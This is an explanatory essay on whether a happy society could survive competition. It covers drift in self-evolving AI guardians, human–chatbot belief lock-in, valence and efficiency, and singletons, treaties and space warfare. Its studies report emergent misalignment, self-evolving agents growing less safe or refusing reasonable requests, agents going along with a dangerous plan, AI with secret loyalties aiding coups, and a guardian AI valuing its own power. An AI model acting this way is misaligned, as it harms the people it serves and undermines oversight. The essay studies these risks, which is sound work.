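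*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which separately trained models became misaligned in nearly the same internal direction. This is a problem for correcting drift by majority vote. If a guardian's copies all learned the same villainous characters from the same texts, a bad experience could push most of them the same way, and they would outvote the few that hadn't changed.

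Supervision by older copies could also fail because the older copies can't understand the newer ones. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that models' language drifted when they learned to solve unfamiliar problems through reinforcement learning with answers a program can check. Models of the same type, trained on the same task with different random seeds, also became harder for one another to understand. This drift isn't a change in values, but a supervisor that can't follow another AI's reasoning will find it hard to notice when that AI's values change.

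*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse the misalignment, and that monitoring a "toxic persona" feature can sometimes detect it before it shows in the model's answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its various answers would be afterwards. An institution that knew what to look for might therefore catch this kind of drift early. But good behaviour that so little data can restore might be lost again after a little more training on bad data.

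A guardian AI would also learn from its own work, as "self-evolving" agents do now by storing memories or updating themselves after each task. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that such agents became less safe even when all their experience was harmless, apparently because they learned to carry out tasks without questioning them. Examples of refusals made them safer, but also made them refuse reasonable requests. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) concludes that experience after release can easily override what a model learned in alignment training.

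*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) claims in its title that safety is "always vanishing" in self-evolving AI societies. It describes agents in an online community that went along with a dangerous plan by treating it as an academic exercise. This shows how a group's safeguards can fail, but one such case isn't enough evidence that they always will.

### Feedback between people and language models

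Even if an institution's AI systems kept their values, its citizens might not keep theirs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people and language models could become stuck together in false beliefs. The paper uses "lock-in" more narrowly than Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do, to mean that an idea becomes dominant and alternatives fade.

The process starts with double counting. A model learns a belief from its users and repeats it to them. They treat it as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the model then learns from their increased confidence. In the paper's mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate some quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as their own. The group is certain to miss the truth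 in the long run if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which old opinions gain or lose weight each time they pass from the people to the AI and back. After fifty round trips, an opinion has about 0.5% of its original weight if the factor is 0.9, but more than 100 times its original weight if the factor is 1.1, and new evidence can't offset it. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1. The result assumes that nobody realises they are hearing their own opinions again. People who checked facts independently, or knew how the AI had formed its view, might avoid this.

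Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. They gave the simulated people varied opinions from Reddit on four controversial questions and had them consult an authority, played by the same model, which only summarised the group's own views. Opinions converged over 200 rounds and ended near one extreme on all four questions. But the simulated people were copies of one model, which might agree more readily than real people would.

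The third test used about 838,000 real conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. If the hypothesis is right, users' ideas should become less varied, particularly after an update that has learned from recent users. On the paper's main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three updates the researchers could examine. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

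The paper describes this as early evidence and acknowledges that the reason variety fell after updates is unknown. Less variety also doesn't amount to a permanent false belief. If the paper is right, though, public deliberation, one of the endorsed sources of change, could stop working while everyone still felt free to disagree. A happy society whose members all consulted the same AI about whether their lives were going well would be particularly vulnerable.

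### What would settle the matter

Qiu and colleagues want randomised trials to test the feedback hypothesis. AI companies could give some users a model that learns from their conversations and others a model that doesn't, then compare how the two groups' beliefs changed. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

To test whether AI systems keep their values, researchers would need to let them learn continually for a long time and regularly compare them with untouched originals. *SEABench* (2026) does part of this by testing whether ordinary self-improvement, without an attacker, leads to lasting unsafe behaviour. A longer test could also change the concepts that define a system's goal, as in de Blanc's corridor, and measure how often separate copies drift the same way. The researchers would have to write down beforehand what the designers wanted in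 difficult cases, so that they could tell whether the intended values had survived rather than just some stable set of values.

A short test can miss a later collapse in safety. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent that stored memories of its work remained about equally safe until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The agents in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* went through at most 800 steps of learning, and the paper leaves open what would happen over longer periods.

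If *n* independent systems each run for a year without drifting, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk of drift is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million systems. Even with a constant risk that low, a single guardian would probably drift within a million years, so its designers would have to rely on other systems to notice and correct the drift. Running more copies at once would give a better estimate of how often they drift in their first year, but it wouldn't reveal a change that takes a thousand years of experience to appear.

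## Whether feeling good is a competitive disadvantage

A happy society whose values never drifted could still lose to its rivals if happiness made its members worse at their work. Whether it would lose depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether conscious minds do useful work more efficiently than unconscious ones, whether good feelings help more than bad ones, and whether caring about the difference puts a society at a disadvantage. Answering one doesn't settle the others. For example, if unconscious machines did all work most efficiently, happy people might still prosper by owning them.

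### What the most efficient minds might feel

Human genes produced minds that feel both pleasure and pain, and Gómez-Emilsson infers that both must be useful under at least some conditions. But natural selection was limited to brains that existing genes could build and to the environments our ancestors lived in. Replicators with better technology might find much more efficient designs. He considers different possibilities for what those designs might feel, and his model of efficiency and valence implies that the competitive disadvantage of caring about how minds feel would be different in each case.

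| What the most efficient minds use | What a world of pure replicators would contain | What it would cost to care about valence |
|---|---|---|
| Only good feelings | Enormous amounts of bliss | Nothing |
| Only bad feelings | Suffering, and minds that feel nothing | A loss of efficiency wherever suffering works best |
| Good feelings for some tasks and bad for others | Both | A loss only in the tasks that bad feelings do best |
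| No feelings | No experience at all | Nothing during work, but happy lives are an extra expense |

Gómez-Emilsson thinks a mixture of good and bad is by far the most likely. He wants to know which tasks favour good feelings, because people could then promote cultures and technologies that depend on those tasks. He also calls this research extremely dangerous, presumably because it would reveal where suffering is an advantage.

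If minds can be efficient without feelings, a society that cares about experience can use the same unfeeling machines as its rivals and lose nothing by doing so. The machines would play the role of Carlsmith's security guard, but without feeling anything. The society would still have to spend resources on its happy members, but they wouldn't have to compete for jobs.

### How the answer depends on what consciousness is

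Functionalists believe that consciousness depends on what a system does, including how its internal parts affect one another, and not on what it is made of. On this view, removing the pain from a mind would require changing its processing. A replicator could still switch to a different process that did the same job without pain. The question is whether the best algorithms for useful work resemble the ones that make people suffer or enjoy themselves. Gómez-Emilsson objects that there may be no definite fact about which algorithm a physical system is running, in which case there may be no definite fact about how it feels either.

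A behaviourist, who looks only at inputs and outputs, would have to say that two systems that do a job identically also feel the same. On this view, switching to another machine that does the job identically could not reduce suffering, so anyone who wanted to reduce it would have to change the job.

Other views hold that consciousness depends on what a system is made of. The same program might then be conscious on only some kinds of hardware, and a pure replicator would use whichever kind needed fewer resources. Consciousness would survive only if the hardware that supports it had some practical advantage.

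Epiphenomenalists believe that experience has no effects. If they are right, selection could not act on feelings directly, and feelings would persist only as by-products of something useful. It would also be a strange coincidence that burns hurt and food tastes good, since we would behave the same way if burns felt good and food tasted bad. Gómez-Emilsson rejects epiphenomenalism and thinks conscious states help brains process information.

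Pearce has tried to explain how billions of separate brain cells produce a single experience of sights, sounds and thoughts. He conjectures that parts of the brain briefly enter a single shared quantum state, a condition physicists call coherence, and that each such state is one moment of experience. Gómez-Emilsson adds that brains might have evolved to use these states to solve problems with many simultaneous requirements, with less energy than any alternative. If so, replicators would have a reason to keep conscious minds.

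Very few scientists accept this. Contact with the surroundings destroys coherence, and a brain is warm, wet and crowded. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that coherent states in neurons would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons take at least a thousandth of a second to do anything, which is about ten billion times longer. Gómez-Emilsson concedes that the brain seems too hot and that the theory looks "exceedingly unlikely", but he likes that it makes testable predictions. Even if the theory were true, it wouldn't follow that pleasant quantum states compute better than unpleasant ones.

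### The dispute over living matter

A more widely discussed view ties consciousness to life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and that life need not be based on carbon. He distinguishes intelligence, or what a system can do, from consciousness, or whether it feels like anything to be that system. He thinks people confuse the two because they consider both distinctively human, so a machine that uses language well also seems to have feelings.

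Seth argues against computational functionalism, the claim that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Digital computers manipulate symbols step by step, and only the order of the steps matters, not how long each takes. Brains may also depend on precise timing, continuous electromagnetic fields and chemicals that diffuse freely between cells. A computer can simulate these processes but usually can't reproduce them exactly. Some biological functions also require a particular material. Seth gives digestion as one example and thinks consciousness could be another.

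The philosopher David Chalmers makes the best-known argument on the other side. He imagines surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, so they keep saying that they see bright colours. If their experience were fading, they would be completely wrong about it while still reasoning normally, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. One reply, based on Seth's point about approximation, is that no digital chip could match a living neuron exactly. A functionalist can answer that brains are noisy and don't need exactness. Neither side has an experiment that the other would accept as decisive.

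If Seth is right, ordinary software replicators would feel nothing, however intelligent they became. Their conscious rivals would need something like a living body, and bodies take much longer to copy than programs. But Seth also allows that some forms of intelligence might need consciousness, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Competition could push engineers toward such machines. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a replicator might copy its design to save energy and become conscious as a result.

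### Whether pleasure is harder to produce than pain

*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012) compares hedonium, the pleasure-maximising material, with "dolorium", which produces as much pain as possible. Shulman's default guess is that hedonium would yield as much pleasure per unit of energy as dolorium would yield pain, because both pleasure and pain have to connect with memory, decisions and conscious reflection, and so should make similar demands on the hardware.

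Human experience suggests otherwise, since the pain of a deadly injury may be stronger than the pleasure of an orgasm. Shulman's explanation is that an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it is likely to gain from one act of sex. The designers of hedonium would have no such reason to limit pleasure.

A commenter on Shulman's post doubted the symmetry between pleasure and pain because many more physical states are deadly than healthy, and because stimulating nerves easily causes horrific pain, whereas pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that these are facts about evolved animals. A body can detect damage at one spot, so a direct connection from nerves to pain was useful, but a designed mind needn't have the same connection.

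Knutsson (2017) raises the more basic objection that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares Shulman's question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One proposal is to count the smallest differences a person can notice, but someone could build a machine that registers a vast number of tiny differences without seeming to suffer much. Knutsson adds that dolorium might be easier to design even if both materials ran equally efficiently. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes a view on which people mainly want to get rid of bothersome needs. On that view, there may be no pleasure beyond complete contentment, and so nothing to match the worst suffering.

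Hedonium does no work, so even if pleasure and pain took exactly the same resources to produce, that wouldn't show that happy workers can compete. Shulman's argument is more relevant to how many resources it takes to act on concern for others' welfare. If pleasure takes no more resources than pain, even weakly benevolent agents could create much more pleasure than pain once the competition is over. Another commenter was less hopeful, because rivals might threaten to create dolorium to extort resources from people who cared about it. Those people would then lose a lot of resources even if pleasure took few to create.

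### Why evolution made happiness temporary

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker model why good feelings fade. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument that helps an animal choose between actions. Happiness is limited to values from 0 to 1, and the animal can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount ε.

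Suppose a forager is deciding where to look for fruit. If happiness rose slowly and evenly with the amount of fruit, two similar places would feel almost the same, and she would often choose the worse one. The best design concentrates the whole range of happiness where it helps her choose. As ε approaches zero, happiness becomes a single step:

V(y) = 1 if y ≥ ŷ, and 0 if y < ŷ.

Here *y* is the amount of fruit she finds, and ŷ is the amount she should expect if she chooses as well as possible. It works like the pupil of an eye, which widens in the dark so that we can still compare dim objects.

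The reference point ŷ has to move when conditions change, or everything would seem equally good in rich times and equally bad in poor ones. In one version of the model, it depends on what she found last time and on how the group's average has changed:

ŷ = her last harvest + today's group average − the last group average.

If she found 10 fruits yesterday while the group's average rose from 8 to 11, her reference point today is 13. Finding 12 makes her unhappy, although it is more than yesterday. If everyone finds the same amounts tomorrow, her reference point falls to 12 and she feels fine again, because she has got used to both her own success and her neighbours'. Her happiness stays the same on average in the long run because only surprises change how she feels.

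This explains why better circumstances alone wouldn't produce lasting bliss, but not why the lowest feeling has to be painful. The 0 and 1 are only labels for the lowest and highest feelings, and the forager would make the same choices if both were pleasant.

### Why a fixed maximum fails and a raised scale might not

Suppose a person can gather berries, which give 4 points of mood, or catch fish, which give 6, and can't feel differences smaller than half a point. The person chooses fish. If engineers fix the person's mood at 10 regardless of the choice, both options feel the same, and the person chooses berries half the time. Pearce's gradients of bliss avoid this by raising the two options to, say, 14 and 16, so the person still chooses fish.

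If no mood above 10 is possible, engineers could try squeezing the old range of 0 to 10 into 8 to 10. Berries would then give 8.8 and fish 9.2, and the person couldn't tell which was better from a difference of only 0.4. The person would need either a higher ceiling or a finer sense of their own mood, and Rayo and Becker expect that both would use more energy.

Their appendix describes another possible disadvantage. They assume that one level of happiness is best for the body, perhaps because it burns the fewest calories, and that each step further from it adds a larger penalty. In a simple version, the penalty is half the square of the distance from that level, and mood varies around it with a standard deviation of one point. Raising everyone's mood by one point then doubles the average penalty, and raising it by three points multiplies it by ten. Engineers could avoid this only by also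 raising the level that is best for the body.

A simple artificial learner can receive higher rewards without being at a disadvantage. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* cites a proof that adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best behaviour of a learner with a fixed lifespan. If the learner lives for *T* steps and gets *c* extra points at each one, every possible plan gains *T* × *c*, so the ranking of the plans stays the same.

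The fixed lifespan matters. A worker that enjoys its job has a reason to drag it out unless what comes afterward is at least as pleasant. Suppose a robot loses a point for every step it spends on a job and stops when the job is done. It loses 5 points if it finishes in five steps and 10 if it finishes in ten, so it hurries. If its designers add two points to each step of work, it gains 5 points by finishing in five steps and 10 by finishing in ten, so it dawdles. They can fix this by continuing to give it two points per step after it finishes. Over ten steps, the quick worker then gets 15 points and the slow one 10.

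It is also unclear whether raising the numbers would remove any suffering. Reducing Suffering quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert, who argues that a robot that enjoyed looking after its injured leg would try to get injured, and one that enjoyed narrowly escaping injury would look for danger. Adding a constant to all the robot's feelings would avoid both problems, but it would still yell for help when injured, just as before, and Schubert suspects that it would still be in pain. A functionalist should agree, because nothing about the robot's processing has changed except a number. Reducing Suffering accepts that people with higher set-points feel better, but their brains also work differently.

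Saving energy may explain why animals have both pleasure and pain. Suppose an animal needs three signals, for bad, ordinary and very good days, and that each uses energy in proportion to its distance from zero. Signals of −1, 0 and +2 use 3 units in total. Making them all pleasant, at 1, 2 and 4, uses 7. Ordinary days are also the most common, so setting their signal at zero saves the most energy. But a digital machine can store 4 in the same number of bits as −1, so it might not need extra energy to make every signal pleasant.

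Punishment sometimes teaches faster than reward. Reducing Suffering reports early experiments in which rats learned to choose between two options faster when researchers only punished mistakes than when they only rewarded correct choices. This may be because, with two options, learning that one is wrong reveals that the other is right, whereas a reward might just reflect a lucky guess. In a human study with four categories, where a mistake reveals much less, the two methods worked equally well. This suggests that the information in feedback matters more than its unpleasantness, and a machine could get the same information without pain.

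### Mood and work in people

Happier people seem to work better, at least for a while. *Happiness and Productivity* (Oswald, Proto and Sgroi, 2015) reports four experiments with about 700 people in total. In three of them, researchers made randomly chosen participants happier, for example by showing them a comedy clip or giving them chocolate and fruit. The participants then added up two-digit numbers and earned money for correct answers. Those whose mood had improved were about 12% more productive. In the fourth experiment, people who had recently experienced a bereavement or serious illness in the family were less happy and less productive. This is weaker evidence about mood, because grief and illness can also leave people tired or distracted.

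Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, looked for the same effect in real jobs. They followed 1,793 sales workers in 11 British Telecom call centres, who rated their happiness each week from 0 to 10. Because good sales might also make people happy, the researchers used the weather to isolate the effect of happiness on sales. Some of the buildings had many windows and others almost none, and gloomy weather lowered workers' mood mainly where they could see it. Calls came from all over the country, so the weather at a call centre shouldn't have affected its customers.

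When the amount of bad weather workers could see rose by one standard deviation, their happiness fell by about 0.2 points and their sales by about 2.5%. Dividing the drop in sales by the drop in happiness gives roughly 12% more sales for each extra point of happiness, or about three more sales a week for a worker who makes 25. A simple comparison of happier and less happy weeks gives only 1.4%. Bellet and colleagues argue that 1.4% is much too low, but the 12% figure is valid only if the weather affected sales only through mood.

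Happier workers sold more mainly because they turned more of their calls into sales. They didn't work longer hours. The effect was strongest when they had to persuade existing customers to renew their contracts, and negligible for routine orders. This gives some support to Gómez-Emilsson's hope that happy people can earn their living, but the advantage seems to come from dealing with other people. It might disappear in an economy where machines mostly sold to other machines.

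A good mood can also make people easier to fool. In *Happy Believers and Sad Skeptics?*, the psychologist Joseph Forgas reviews his experiments, in which people in a good mood were more likely to accept misleading information, believe what others told them and see meaning in random material, while a bad mood made them more sceptical. *On being happy and gullible* (2008) also found that bad moods improved people's ability to detect deception and good moods reduced it. This may be because of where people direct their attention. *The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection* predicts that sad people pay more attention to what a speaker says, and happy people to obvious cues such as gestures, which are a worse guide to lying.

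This weakness would matter a lot to Gómez-Emilsson's academies, which are supposed to be impossible to outsmart. But the experiments changed people's moods only slightly and briefly, so they don't show that someone with a permanently high set-point would stay gullible, or that training couldn't correct the gullibility.

### Why designed minds might be different

Everyone in these studies was conscious, so the studies didn't test whether an unconscious worker would have done better. They also covered only temporary changes in mood. If Rayo and Becker are right, people may respond mainly to feeling better than they expected, and a permanent improvement in mood might have no lasting effect on their work.

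The link between mood and performance may be an accident of human evolution. Burnham and Phelan (2023) argue in *Biological welfare economics* that natural selection shaped all human emotions solely to change behaviour in ways that increased reproductive success. A good mood may have told our ancestors that it was safe to explore and trust people, which would explain why people in a good mood sell more and are more gullible. Designers of a new mind could try to keep its mood high and give it a separate system for spotting lies, but they might equally find that a system without feelings did both jobs better.

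### What would settle these questions

To find out whether consciousness is useful, researchers would need a reliable test for it. They could then look for a task that conscious systems do with less energy, time or data than any unconscious system. A single machine that felt nothing but did everything people can do, using no more energy, would show that consciousness isn't necessary. If epiphenomenalism is true, no such comparison could show that experience itself helps, because any advantage would come from the physical process that produces it.

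Testing whether good feelings work better than bad ones also requires a way to measure valence. Engineers could build the most efficient mind they can for a job, then the most efficient one that never feels bad, and compare them. A trial in people could randomly assign some of them a safe treatment that raises their hedonic set-point, then follow the treated and untreated groups for decades, recording their earnings, injuries and losses to fraud.

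Most of the competitive disadvantage of caring would also come from the difference between the two machines and the resources carers used to measure valence and resist threats. This disadvantage could be too small for an experiment to detect and still affect selection. The 95% range for Bellet and colleagues' main estimate is about 3% to 24% more sales per point of happiness. Yet a disadvantage of only 0.1% per generation would shrink a lineage's share as surely as the 1% in the earlier calculation, but ten times more slowly.

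## Whether a good state could be defended, and what the defence would cost

A small competitive disadvantage shrinks a happy society's share only if its rivals are free to outgrow it. Four arrangements might restrain them: a singleton, a treaty enforced by AI that all sides trust, many separate territories that are hard to conquer, and a ban on creating locust-like agents. The society would also have to guard against pure replicators appearing among its own citizens or machines, as well as at its borders. Most arrangements that could protect a happy society could also protect a cruel one.

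### A single authority

A singleton, as Bostrom defines it in *What is a Singleton?*, can prevent any threat to its supremacy, so it could protect a happy society by stopping replicators before they became powerful. It could also end arms races and races to settle space, which independent powers might be unable to end.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this might take surprisingly little control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would mainly have to watch for people building weapons that could destroy or resist it, and for people leaving for parts of space it didn't govern, where they could found a rival civilisation. If certain arguments could make its AI systems disloyal, it would also have to stop those arguments from spreading, but the three authors think this is unlikely.

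They also consider the extreme case, in which a loyal AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world economy then produced. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. The yearly bill would fall to about $2.3 trillion after one decade at the faster rate, or $3.2 trillion after three decades at the slower rate. Constant surveillance would therefore be cheap only with much cheaper computing or a much larger economy, and the three authors expect AGI to bring both.

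Watching other AI systems could be harder than watching people, because a guardian might not understand what a more capable AI was doing. The institution might therefore have to own the most advanced AI or ban anything better. The three authors are also unsure about cybersecurity. If one institution runs everything, a single successful hack might cause trouble everywhere, which it couldn't do if power were more spread out.

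The institution protects whatever its founders chose, which may not include happiness. A happy society would be safe under a singleton only if the singleton valued it, and would otherwise be unable to defend itself.

### When the protector is the danger

Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) treats world government as a danger in its own right. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and 25% if it fell to one. These are one economist's guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he relies on independent countries as a safeguard. This fits his view that the example of freer countries weakened Soviet party members' faith.

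Caplan also estimated the risk if genetic tests for personality became cheap and accurate. He put it at 3% if parents remained free to make their own choices and 10% if governments regulated reproduction extensively. The higher figure is a problem for Pearce because his programme would eventually need some authority to control births almost everywhere. Even if the first officials only wanted children to be happy, later ones could use the same power to make them obedient.

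A small group might also capture the authority while others were still building it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. AI that replaced soldiers and officials would remove this safeguard. The researchers are particularly worried about AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI. They recommend that outsiders audit AI systems for hidden loyalties and that no single group control the most powerful ones.

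Finnveden also co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. Together, the two works describe how loyal AI would make an established institution very hard to overthrow, while making it easier for a few people to establish one without anyone else's consent. Safeguards matter most before the guardian has full power, because there may be no way to remove it afterwards.

Carlsmith compares preventing rivals from arising to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He thinks people tend to imagine central control as they would design it. The actual system might be totalitarian, or merely incompetent and stagnant, keeping newcomers out while its own work gets worse. Such a system could keep a happy society safe but also ban the experiments that would have led it to a better state.

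He also doubts that control this thorough is possible. Selection operates on ideas, factions and departments as well as whole societies, so a guardian would have to restrain it at every level, including within itself. For example, a security department that kept asking for a larger budget would tend to grow at the expense of departments that asked only for what they needed. Over enough time, the guardian might come to value its own power more than the people it protected.

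### Treaties that AI enforces

Rival powers might be able to protect what each values without submitting to one ruler. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the powers could jointly design AI systems to embody a compromise and give those systems enough military strength to enforce it.

An AI that could enforce agreements would address what political scientists call a commitment problem. Suppose two countries are fighting over something worth 1, and war would destroy a fifth of it. Each has an even chance of winning today, so each expects 0.4 from fighting. In ten years, the first country's chance of winning will rise to 80%, so it will expect 0.64 from a war and could demand at least that much. Since that would leave the second country with at most 0.36, it does better by attacking now and expecting 0.4, although both would prefer to split the prize peacefully and get 0.5 each. A promise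 to keep splitting it is worthless if nobody can enforce it later, but an AI that could enforce it would remove the reason for war.

The treaty's inspectors would have to detect secret armies and military AI loyal to only one side. They would also have to be sure that the enforcing AI was not secretly loyal to one country, since that country would gain the advantage the treaty was supposed to prevent. If nobody can reliably inspect an AI's goals, this treaty could be more dangerous than an ordinary one, which leaves both sides with their own weapons.

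Countries have a reason to bargain while they are roughly equal, but a country that expects to pull far ahead within a year may prefer to wait. An enforcer strong enough to defeat any signatory would itself be close to a singleton, although its job might be limited to enforcing a few rules.

Treaties could work across space as well. A message to a distant galaxy takes millions of years, so each settlement would need its own copy of the enforcer. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that settlements with the same origin could carry identical instructions for settling differences when they met again. A treaty would not restrain an alien civilisation that had never signed it.

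A treaty favours good states of consciousness slightly more than a singleton does, because several parties have to accept it. People who hate suffering could give up territory in return for a ban on torturing digital minds. But a cruel regime could also sign on the condition that nobody interfere with how it treated its own subjects. Gómez-Emilsson's academies would be in a weak position, since a small group with no army would depend on a stronger party to care about it or value what it sold.

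### How quickly space could be settled

If no authority controls everyone, a happy society's safety may depend on who reaches new territory first. In *Eternity in Six Hours*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013) study how hard it would be to spread beyond our galaxy. They imagine self-replicating machines taking Mercury apart over about thirty years and using the material to surround the sun with solar collectors. The energy would launch probes towards other galaxies, where each probe would build more. By their count, probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and 4.1 billion at 99% of it. The launches might need only about six hours of the sun's output.

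A rough calculation shows why the energy is so small. A probe of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

At 99% of the speed of light, γ is about 7.1, so a one-tonne probe needs about 5.5 × 10²⁰ joules. The sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules per second. Sending one probe to each of the 4.1 billion galaxies would take the sun's entire output for about an hour and forty minutes. At half the speed of light, sending one to each of the 116 million galaxies would take about four seconds of that output. These figures assume perfect efficiency and leave out spare probes and the fuel for slowing down, which could increase them many times over.

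If Armstrong and Sandberg are right, one determined group that controlled the sun's energy could start settling much of the reachable universe before anyone else had decided whether to do so. The group would need self-replicating machines that still worked reliably after billions of years of travel, and nobody knows how to build them.

A head start may matter less if the first probes are slow. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. A probe moving at 99% of the speed of light could leave 250,000 years after one moving at 90% and still get there first. But a probe moving at 99.9% could overtake the 99% probe only if it left within about 23,000 years of it. Once probes travel almost as fast as light, later ones can't catch up, so the first to launch is the first to arrive. People who want to reflect before they settle space are therefore safer if early probes are slow or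 if everyone agrees to wait.

Cautious institutions might also not try to settle space at all. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a self-described quick draft, points out that friendly AI may answer to companies, police forces or governments whose mandates don't include it. Such an AI could protect the Earth perfectly while a less scrupulous one took everything beyond it.

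A reader of Carlsmith's talk adds that a launch may be impossible to undo, whether attack or defence turns out to be easier. If attack is easier, the settlements may one day destroy one another, and if defence is easier, nobody will be able to stop a settlement that tortures its inhabitants.

### Attack and defence between galaxies

Wiblin's *War in space* presents Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilisations that each control a whole galaxy and have no major technology left to invent. Millidge assumes that nothing can travel faster than light and concludes that a well-prepared defender would have a large advantage.

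The most frightening weapon is a laser powered by the stars of an entire galaxy, because its light would arrive without warning. Wiblin puts its possible power at 10³⁵ watts and the energy needed to blow the Earth apart at about 10³² joules. He says destroying the Earth would take a few microseconds, although his figures imply about a thousandth of a second, which is still too short for anyone on Earth to respond.

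The laser's weakness is that its users have to aim with old information. An attacker in Andromeda would see targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to reach them. If a space habitat changed its velocity by one metre per second just after the attacker's last view of it, it would be about 160 billion kilometres from its expected position when the beam arrived, ignoring gravity. An attacker who didn't know which way it had moved would need about 600 trillion shots with a beam as wide as the Earth to cover the area where it could be.

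At only ten light-years, the same habitat would have moved about 630,000 kilometres, and about 10,000 shots would cover the area. The defender's advantage is therefore much smaller between neighbouring stars, and smaller still within one solar system. An analysis of wars between galaxies does little to show that a happy society could defend itself against enemies in its own solar system.

An attacker could also launch missiles at close to the speed of light, with sensors that let them choose targets as they approached. Light from the launch would arrive before the missiles did. The longest possible warning is

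D × (c/v − 1),

where *D* is the distance in light-years, *v* is the missile's speed and *c* is the speed of light. From Andromeda, this is about 280,000 years at 90% of the speed of light and 25,000 years at 99%. From a star ten light-years away, a missile at 99% would arrive 37 days after the light from its launch.

Defenders would only need to deflect the missile. If it was still a light-year away and moving at 90% of the speed of light, a sideways push of one metre per second would make it miss by about 35,000 kilometres, unless it could steer back. A laser could give it that push and blind its sensors using far less energy than the attacker had used to launch it. Invasion ships would be easier targets, because they would have to slow down, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

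*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique, finds the conclusion probably right but disputes several steps. It objects, for example, that lasers spread across a galaxy couldn't coordinate during a battle, because no signal between them can travel faster than light. This would weaken the attacker, which supports the conclusion but undermines the most dramatic part of the scenario.

### What defence dominance would protect

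Defence dominance deters some attackers more than others. Suppose an attacker must spend 100 times as many resources as the defender to take a territory. A defender who spends slightly more than 1% of the territory's value is then safe from anyone who wants it for its resources, even a paperclip maximiser, because conquest would use up more resources than it gained.

An attacker who hates the defender is harder to deter than a greedy one. If the hateful attacker has 1,000 times the defender's wealth and is willing to spend it all, the defender would need ten times the wealth it has to be safe. So a small happy society could survive among greedy neighbours but still fall to a large fanatical one.

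The defender also has to live in a way that makes defence easy. Wiblin advises leaving planets and stars, taking hydrogen out of the stars for fuel, and spreading people among billions of habitats that keep changing course. This would use energy less efficiently than building around stars. It would also separate people who might want to be together, which matters for a society that values closeness as much as Gómez-Emilsson's does. Each habitat could still hold a large community, but friends in habitats a light-year apart would wait two years for a reply.

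Having many separate territories insures against losing every happy society. Suppose each of 100 happy societies has an independent 90% chance of staying happy. On average, 90 will, and it is practically certain that at least one will, but the chance that all of them will is only about one in 38,000. A singleton with the same 90% chance would either keep everyone happy or lose everything. People who most want some happiness to survive should prefer separate territories, while people who most want to prevent any terrible society may prefer a singleton, if they can make it trustworthy.

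This comparison assumes that the societies would fail independently. If they all used the same AI design, a flaw in it could ruin every one of them. Each territory would also need its own government to stop replicators from emerging inside it, so even under defence dominance, every society would have to build a trustworthy authority, though on a smaller scale.

A secure border protects whoever is behind it, including rulers who create enormous suffering. Their neighbours can't stop them by war, even a just one. The neighbours might still be able to pay the rulers to stop, but that would give other rulers a reason to threaten to create suffering too.

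### How likely defence dominance is

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space conflict favours the defender in most respects at about 80%, and concluded that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. That figure follows only if locusts would ruin everything in an offence-dominant universe and almost nothing in a defence-dominant one. But even if defence were easy, locusts could do a lot of damage by reaching unclaimed galaxies first.

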